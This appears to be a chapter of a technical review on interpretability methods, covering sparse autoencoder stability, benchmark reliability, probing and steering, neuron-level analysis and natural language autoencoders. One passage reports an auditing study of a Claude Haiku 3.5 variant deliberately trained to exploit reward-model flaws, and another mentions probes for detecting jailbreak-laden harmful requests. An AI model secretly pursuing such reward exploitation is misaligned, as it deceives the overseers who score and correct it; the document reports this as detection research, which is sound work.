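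Agreement between runs depends heavily on the SAE's settings. In the embedding models Peng and colleagues studied, 92% of latents matched between runs with 512 latents, 87% with 4,096 and 54% with 32,768, although the largest SAE also had twice as many active latents. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased agreement, while more latents or a higher k reduced it. They also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in *Gemma Scope* started from the same random seed, so similarities between SAEs in that collection may overstate how reproducible the method's results are.

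Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared across runs. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

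| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

More training helped only up to a point, with about 8% of TopK latents still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable latents fired less often. Removing four times as many of them to compensate still damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones. Descriptions of the unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

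Gerasimov and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2. The share of stable latents fell sharply, even though many latents still had high interpretability scores. Measuring stability can therefore reveal a failure that automated interpretability scoring misses.

### Different latents in the same subspace

A latent that varies between training runs can still reflect real features. If several features lie in one plane, SAEs can divide that plane in many equally good ways. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

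A similar pattern appeared in GPT-2, where the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also accounted for most of the variation among another SAE's unstable latents. Two training runs can therefore learn different individual latents that span mostly the same subspace. This supports studying groups of latents together, as with the circle of weekdays.

But the shared subspace is large. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents spanned the equivalent of 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (about 450 to 500), compared with about 80% for stable latents. Two SAEs trained on the same activations could share a subspace this large and still differ in most of what they represent within it. The researchers also acknowledge that their explanation may not cover every unstable latent.

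A stable latent isn't necessarily correct, either. PCA, for example, can return the same mixtures of features every time. ReLU SAEs were the most stable in the table, but other types beat them on five of the eight SAEBench tests. Raising k from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable TopK latents from 5% to 12%, yet an L0 that is too low can make latents mix correlated features. Choosing an SAE only for its stability could therefore favour one that makes the same mistake in every run.

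### Noise in the benchmark

Small differences between SAEs may also come from the tests themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench tests five times on the same *Gemma Scope* SAE, changing only the random seed. The table shows how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
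|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing, one latent, larger version | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| SCR, ten latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The larger probing test uses 113 datasets instead of five. On the original version, Korznikov's trained SAE led the frozen decoder by 0.029, which is too small to detect reliably from one run of each. Averaging over three runs helps, but these figures don't include variation from retraining the SAEs.

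A score can be precise and still fail to measure how well an SAE recovers the true features. When Chanin followed four SAEs through training, their SCR and TPP scores fell if the test removed 500 latents, which would suggest that training made the SAEs worse. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin compared the scores of 35 SAEs with how closely their directions matched the true ones. For SCR, the rank correlation was 0.65 with ten latents removed but −0.64 with 500. For TPP with ten removed, it was −0.03. Even with ten removed, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

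Probing did better, with a correlation of 0.70 when it used one latent to detect single features. With 16 latents, however, the test could no longer distinguish good SAEs from better ones, because almost all of them scored above 99% accuracy on single features, even though none had a dictionary close to perfect.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. This weakens some earlier comparisons, including the whitening results for removing a misleading association and ICA's advantage when removing a few directions. Chanin's audit did not cover absorption, so it doesn't affect the evidence that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption.

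Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three runs of each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL and the larger probing test with one latent and with five. Researchers who use one run of most other tests to choose between similar SAEs may be choosing at random.

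### What a convincing test would need

The evidence needed for a claim about a feature depends on the claim. Shi and colleagues rank such claims on six levels, from the feature's presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A good probing score supports a claim near the bottom, but one near the top requires changing the feature and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

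A test of whether SAEs find learned features should include partly random SAEs and SAEs trained on random transformers. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines with the same data and settings as any new architecture, then comparing the gaps on each measure separately. Each of their baselines leaves the encoder, the decoder or both free to learn, so a stricter baseline would keep both near their random starting points.

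The score also needs checking on artificial data whose features overlap, correlate and form hierarchies. It should rise as an SAE recovers more of the true features, and it should be highest for a perfect dictionary. On a language model, the difference in score between trained SAEs and the baselines should be larger than the variation across training runs and larger than the variation across repeated evaluations.

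To test an individual latent, researchers could write down what it represents and predict what changing it will do on new prompts. They could then make changes of the same size along the latent's direction, random directions and the matching directions from other training runs. If the predictions hold for the latent and its matches but not for the random directions, that would be good evidence that the SAE has found something the model uses. If several directions in the same subspace work equally well, the subspace is probably a better unit of analysis than the latent.

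## Detecting concepts and steering models with the extracted directions

Researchers can also judge a direction by whether it outperforms simpler methods at a practical task. Most of the evidence concerns detecting a concept in a model's activations and steering the model towards it. Entanglement can interfere with both, because a detector also responds to overlapping features and an edit along one direction also changes other features.

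### Probing 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compares SAE probes with five baselines on a collection of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page. In the main experiments, each method classifies a text from its last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes use sparse probing with 16 or 128 latents. The baselines are logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all applied to the original activations.

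They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. If many SAE probes are tried, a few will win on the test data by luck, so the researchers chose the best method for each task on separate validation data. They then compared test scores with and without SAE probes among the candidate methods.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers found no meaningful improvement with scarce data, unbalanced classes or mislabelled examples, though they had expected SAEs to help more in these conditions. When the test text was of a different kind from the training text, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

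In one of these tests, the probe had to recognise the phrase "living room" after seeing only English examples. The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was broader than what it detected. Some latents do fire in several languages, such as the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet.

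Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation across a whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share where SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the baselines a learned way to combine tokens.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. Their 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests and ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, additions meant to get around a model's safeguards. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. A further test set of 3,850 prompts used different sources, jailbreaks and innocent requests. The team expected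 SAE probes to do well on this set because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

An ordinary linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new prompts of familiar kinds, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

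The SAE's reconstruction had also lost relevant information. On familiar prompts, a linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations. The gap grew to 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts, so testing only on familiar prompts would have missed most of the loss.

Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAEs had learned the relevant concepts badly or harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts. The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority because of this experiment and other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge. They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, but no longer thought a little more work would make models easy to interpret.

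A linear probe has an easier task than an SAE because it needs only one direction that separates two classes and doesn't have to break the rest of the activation into concepts. In the first-letter task, for example, a probe could detect that "short" starts with S even though absorption had kept the SAE's latent for that letter from activating.

### Probes on persona components

Linear probes can also fail on unfamiliar data, and PCA may help them. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) applied the method behind the Assistant Axis to Llama 3.2 3B, using eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. It did the same for sycophancy with ten other characters. In both cases, PC1 separated the harmful characters from the harmless ones.

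They then took activations from ten other datasets and trained probes on only the scores for the first three components. For most pairs of datasets, a probe trained on one and tested on the other did better than a probe on the full activations. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, some of the three-score probes did worse than probes on the full activations. This tradeoff is plausible because three scores can capture few of a dataset's quirks but also omit useful detail.

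The evidence is still thin. The study covers two small Llama models, one of its test sets has only 22 examples, and the researchers explored several families of characters before settling on these. They also didn't compare their probes with SAEs.

### Adding a direction to the residual stream

To steer with latent i, a researcher adds a multiple of its decoder direction to the residual stream:

x′ = x + s dᵢ

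Clamping, which made Claude call itself the Golden Gate Bridge, is a form of steering in which the strength s varies by token. It adds (t − fᵢ)dᵢ, where fᵢ is the latent's activation and t is the target, and leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other methods for detecting concepts and steering models towards them. They tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, and took the concepts from automated descriptions of *Gemma Scope* latents. A language model gave each steered response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any rating makes it zero. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and scored the methods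 on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA finetuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

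LoRA trains a small set of added weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction per concept for detection and steering together. The PCA baseline used the first principal component of the examples that contained the concept. Centring removes what those examples share, as in Chen and colleagues' sycophancy study, but using all the examples instead made no significant difference.

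The linear probe was among the best detectors and the worst at steering. Overlap between features may be part of the reason. Take the French and cooking directions, f₁ and f₂, at 60 degrees to each other. A French detector that ignores cooking has to be perpendicular to f₂, which gives

w = f₁ − 0.5f₂

Projecting the residual stream onto w removes the interference from cooking, but adding w to the residual stream adds one unit of French and subtracts half a unit of cooking. So when features overlap, the best direction for detecting one is not the best direction for adding it.

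In the two SAE rows, using labelled examples to choose a latent greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. This suggests that knowing when a latent fires isn't enough to predict what steering with it will do.

### Choosing better latents

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor descriptions partly explain the SAEs' low scores, because automated descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens rather than abstract concepts. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) proposes choosing latents by their effects. It gives each latent two scores based on the tokens that its decoder direction should promote. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the latent, and the output score measures how well they match the effect of amplifying it. Latents with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input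 scores were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automated descriptions with tags that people had given their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and on few others, removed those with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents worked about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. Prompting was still better. Filtering by output score helped only modestly, so most of the gain came from matching latents to labels better.

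This shows that some latents steer well, but a search for a particular concept may not find one that does. The new concepts may also have been easier, since prompting scores rose too. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for checking what a latent represents than for controlling a deployed model.

Splitting may also weaken steering, because a single latent may represent only part of a concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy. Latents with directions similar to a linear probe's for the concept tended to steer about as well as the top-scoring ones, so adding them may recover some of the parts of the concept that splitting spread across latents.

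### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five architectures and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated test and steering with the *AxBench* procedure. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's tau) was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

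The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a correlation of 0.54 at an L0 of 50. It was slightly negative at L0s of 520 and 820, though the uncertainty at each L0 was large.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over selection by output score. With the latents selected this way, the correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its steering score was about zero. These comparisons between whole SAEs show that choosing an SAE for its interpretability score is a weak way to get good steering. They don't show whether the clearest latents within one SAE steer better than the others.

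### Side effects

Steering with one latent can change many others. For a small edit, the change in a latent j at a later layer is approximately

change in latent j ≈ s (gⱼ · dᵢ)

where gⱼ points in the direction to which latent j is most sensitive. An edit therefore spreads when dᵢ overlaps with many of these directions, much as overlap causes interference when a probe reads a feature.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether researchers can predict the side effects of steering in advance. For 300 latents in each of four models, Duan measured how consistently steering changed the next-token scores across contexts (stability) and how many later latents moved noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on those scores (collateral spread). The predictors included how crowded the latent's decoder direction was, which other latents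 it fired with, and which tokens it directly promoted.

Together, these predictors did better than a latent's firing frequency or typical activation alone. Crowding was the most useful predictor in GPT-2 small, while direct effects on tokens best predicted collateral spread in Pythia-70M. When Duan used the predictions to choose new latents, the chosen latents were less disruptive in both GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, but more stable only in GPT-2 small. Duan added only one unit of each decoder direction, while Jørgensen and Hansen clamped latents to values between 100 and 575, so the predictions may not hold for edits strong enough to change a model's behaviour.

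A latent's effect can also vary for reasons that a better dictionary wouldn't remove. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many contexts and compared how Gemma 2 2B's next-token scores changed. Few latents had an effect with one consistent direction. The effects of latents involved in recalling a city's country often stayed within a few dimensions. Latents involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt, or applying a made-up rule, mostly had scattered effects.

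We should expect this scatter from a latent that helps with copying, because removing it affects whichever word the model was about to copy, and that word changes with the prompt. Such a latent can have a clear role and still be useless for steering the model towards a particular output.

### Replacing several layers at once

Errors build up when researchers replace activations at several layers with SAE reconstructions. Suppose the SAE at layer 6 reconstructs the activation x₆ as x₆ + e₆, where e₆ is the error. By layer 12, the activation is approximately x₁₂ + Je₆, where the matrix J describes how the layers in between transform a small change. This input differs from the normal activations that the layer 12 SAE was trained on, and that SAE adds an error of its own.

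Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, trained each later SAE only on what an earlier layer could not predict. They fitted a linear map with an offset, x₁₂ ≈ Ax₆ + b, and trained the SAE at layer 12 on the remainder, r = x₁₂ − Ax₆ − b. When both layers are replaced, the second SAE receives

(x₁₂ + Je₆) − A(x₆ + e₆) − b = r + (J − A)e₆

If A is close to J, the earlier error almost cancels, and the SAE receives the kind of input it was trained on. The error still reaches layer 12's output because the method adds the prediction from layer 6 back in.

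In Gemma 2 9B, replacing four to seven layers with ordinary SAEs raised the model's loss by 1.59 to 2.37, while residualised SAEs raised it by 0.74 to 1.09. Even an increase of 0.74 roughly halves the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token. In Pythia-1.4B, residualised SAEs did better than ordinary ones with 160 or 320 active latents per layer but worse with 40 or 80.

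The comparison somewhat favours residualised SAEs, because each later reconstruction also uses latents from earlier layers. In Pythia, replacing four layers at once with ordinary SAEs did less damage than the combined damage from replacing each layer separately, so the errors accumulated without compounding.

### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

The probing and steering comparisons all tested concepts that the researchers had chosen in advance. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs may be weaker for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. They think this distinction explains why SAEs have done well in some studies and badly in others. A linear probe is hard to beat when labelled examples exist, but researchers can't train one for a concept they haven't thought of.

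While preparing its harmful-intent data, the DeepMind team found that one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training its final probes, so the SAE may have contributed to the linear probe's nearly perfect score.

Kantamneni and colleagues measured a similar benefit on CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences that people labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, including many sentences labelled "grammatical". When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from the original label for 25% of them. On those sentences, the latent matched the majority vote more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels did. This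 makes sense because the SAE was never trained to reproduce the labelling errors.

Logistic regression also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences, so the SAE wasn't essential for discovering the problem. The SAE's practical advantage is that it separates the differences between two sets of text into many patterns, often already described, while a linear probe combines them into one direction.

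Automated descriptions of latents still need checking. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone auditing a model for deception could miss a relevant latent if its description were this inaccurate.

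## Whether activations are the right place to look for features

PCA and SAEs find directions using only the activations at one layer, not what later layers do with those activations. A direction can therefore describe the activations well without matching anything the model uses in its computation. Critics of these methods distinguish features of the activations, which give the shortest description of the vectors at one layer, from features of the model, which give the simplest account of how the model computes each layer's results from the previous layer's.

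Activations can contain patterns that the model never learned to use, because they depend on the input text and reflect its patterns. Suppose every input to a small model is a pair of numbers (x, y) on a complicated curve, but the model treats x and y as unrelated. The curve will still show up in the activations, and a researcher could mistake it for something the model has learned. Similarly, the latents of the SAEs trained on random transformers often had accurate descriptions, although the transformers had learned nothing.

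### A direction that only the next layer reveals

Even when the model uses what it computes, the activations may not show which direction matters. Suppose an MLP with ten neurons only approximates x² for an input x. Each neuron computes ReLU(ax + b) with its own a and b, and the output is a weighted sum of the ten results. The rest of the model uses only this sum, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron activations matters, and it can't be identified from the activations alone.

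A smaller version with two neurons shows what PCA and an SAE would find. Let h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), so that the output is

h₁ + h₂ = |x|

If x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, PC1 is the difference h₁ − h₂, which equals x and explains 80% of the variance. PC2 is the sum h₁ + h₂, which is all the model uses, and it explains the other 20%. If a researcher kept only PC1, the output would be 0.5 for every input.

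An SAE with two latents, one for positive x and one for negative x, could reconstruct every activation exactly. Both latents would be easy to interpret, but the next layer gives the same output for x and −x.

In this example, a researcher could find the right direction by looking at the output weights. That gets much harder if the model runs many such calculations in the same neurons. For example, 40,000 neurons might compute 80,000 functions, each using ten neurons, and write the results to a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. Each function has its own ten-dimensional subspace, these subspaces overlap, and perhaps only one direction in each matters later in the model. An SAE trained on those neurons' activations could return many latents that almost make sense but interact with the next layer in complicated ways.

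### Using gradients or weights

Ablation and clamping are a partial answer because they show whether the model responds to a direction. But they only test directions that a method has already chosen from the activations. If the method never finds |x|, ablating its latents won't reveal it.

A gradient can help earlier, when the researcher is still choosing directions. It measures how the output responds to a small change in each activation. In the two-neuron example, it is (1, 1) for every nonzero input, which is the direction the model uses. Some SAE variants also use later computation, including end-to-end SAEs, which train on how the reconstruction changes the model's output, and transcoders. None of these methods is known to handle every counterexample, and a gradient taken through thousands of overlapping calculations would mix many directions.

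A more radical option is to decompose the weights instead of the activations, since the weights determine everything the model can compute. This is harder because a model has far more weights than activations at any one layer. Weights also have no meaning apart from the inputs. A researcher who knows exactly how a classifier separates A from B still can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are.

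### The case for reading neurons directly

A simpler way to stay close to the model's computation is to study its neurons directly. Researchers turned to SAEs partly because neurons seemed impossible to interpret, as they did in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread this evidence and that most neurons can be understood without any decomposition.

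Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1, the image model behind the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would suggest.

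In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Many poles that seemed to mix ideas had developed from a single idea during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

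These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and advises against relying heavily on a single score.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) gives more detailed measurements for another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides its MLPs into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

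They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell whether a passage would activate the neuron, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that could be repaired.
- Text written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

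The first test is fairly easy because it uses random text, and even a vague description can distinguish relevant passages from unrelated ones. The second is more convincing because it checks the description against the model's behavior, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Most had one role that mattered far more than any other, and the rest had a few roles that one could distinguish by tracing which other neurons were involved.

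Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons can explain a model's behavior on specific tasks about as sparsely as SAE latents. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement.

### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Two researchers at Anthropic approached the question from the output side. An MLP neuron always writes along one fixed vector, so the MLP adds

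a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

to the residual stream, where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is its vector. A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may therefore still make the same contribution in all of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic until one sees that it promotes the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John.

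Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

This approach would also work for the two-neuron example. A researcher who looked only at what activates h₁ and h₂ would call them "positive x" and "negative x", but their output weights show that they have the same effect.

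The 1% figure depends on the Jacobian lens, the tool used to read the output vectors. The lens measures how a small change at one layer affects later layers, averages this over many token positions, and uses the result to identify the concepts a vector represents. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that some positions add very noisy gradients to this average, and described an improved version of the lens that discards groups of activations with poor readouts.

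In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text and steer models without labelled training examples. Their detection was better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers, and their steering worked about as well as trained methods.

### How far the neuron results generalise

A neuron can seem easy to interpret because of the text used to test it. The LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) asks Goodfire to repeat its tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Unfamiliar inputs like these matter most for safety, and a good description of what a neuron does on ordinary text may not predict what it does on them.

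Goodfire's sparsity result also came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied a similar test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose. The other three families of dense models, which use the whole MLP for every token, followed the same pattern:

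| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These counts mean that a nearly complete account of one token involves more neurons as models grow, even if explaining one narrow behavior takes only a hundred. They are compatible with the claim that individual neurons are readable.

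The type of model also matters. Goodfire's test excluded the one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model needed about 12% of its active neurons to meet the same limit, still fewer than any Gemma 3 model needed. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) found that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, but Cammarata considers the two kinds roughly similar.

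Some of the difference may come from how tokens are sorted rather than from the neurons. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the model's router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups as within the router's. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model.

### Readable neurons in a crowded residual stream

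The residual stream may not be readable even if neurons are. A neuron has its own nonlinearity, which makes it useful as a separate unit. The residual stream's coordinates have no such role in theory, although Elhage and colleagues found that they stand out somewhat in trained models. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, because compression is much more necessary in the stream and having it in both places would create too much interference.

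The residual stream of the largest Gemma 3 model has 5,376 dimensions, and by the last layer about 286,000 needed neurons have written to it. If their vectors pointed in random directions and had equal strength, the interference along any one of them would typically be √(286,000/5,376) ≈ 7 times as large as that neuron's own contribution. This is only a rough guide, because real vectors aren't random and some neurons write much more strongly than others. But if most neurons have distinct functions, the case for superposition in the residual stream becomes stronger.

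A researcher can avoid part of this problem by recording each neuron's activation before the model sums the outputs, but later layers receive only the sum. The connection from neuron i to a later neuron j depends on the dot product of wᵢ with the direction that neuron j reads, and overlap can make this product large even when the two neurons are unrelated. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. They point out that these weights would exist even if researchers had a perfect set of features.

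Neurons also leave out part of the residual stream, since the embeddings and attention heads write to it too. An SAE trained on the stream covers all three sources, but its latents are estimates, whereas a neuron's activation and output vector are exact. The neuron results therefore weaken the case for training SAEs on MLP activations more than for training them on the residual stream.

### Describing an activation in words

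A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of active latents with a written description of the whole activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to recover h. Training reduces the average of

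‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because without this step the text sometimes became garbled. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in activations scaled to length one. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, so the two copies don't seem to rely on a hidden code.

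The main advantage of an NLA's descriptions over a dictionary is that they can express a combination of ideas that has no latent of its own. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

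In a more systematic test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Agents with an NLA could identify this motive without seeing the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea connecting them. The NLA's two parts started as copies of the altered model, which gave it an advantage because they already contained knowledge of those flaws.

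That advantage is also a reason for caution, because a verbalizer is a whole language model that can add inferences of its own, while an SAE's encoder applies a simple fixed calculation. The verbalizer's descriptions often contained false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that wasn't in the passage. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

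An NLA also lacks the measurable parts of a dictionary, so it can't show which direction in the activation led to a statement or how two concepts are arranged relative to each other. Monitoring every token with an NLA is impractical because each activation requires hundreds of tokens of output. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

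The same objection applies to NLAs. An NLA is trained to reconstruct one layer's activations, so its descriptions could include information that the model never uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this in a few cases by editing a description, reconstructing activations from the original and edited versions, and adding the difference to the residual stream. When they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", Claude Opus 4.6 changed its poem to match about half the time.
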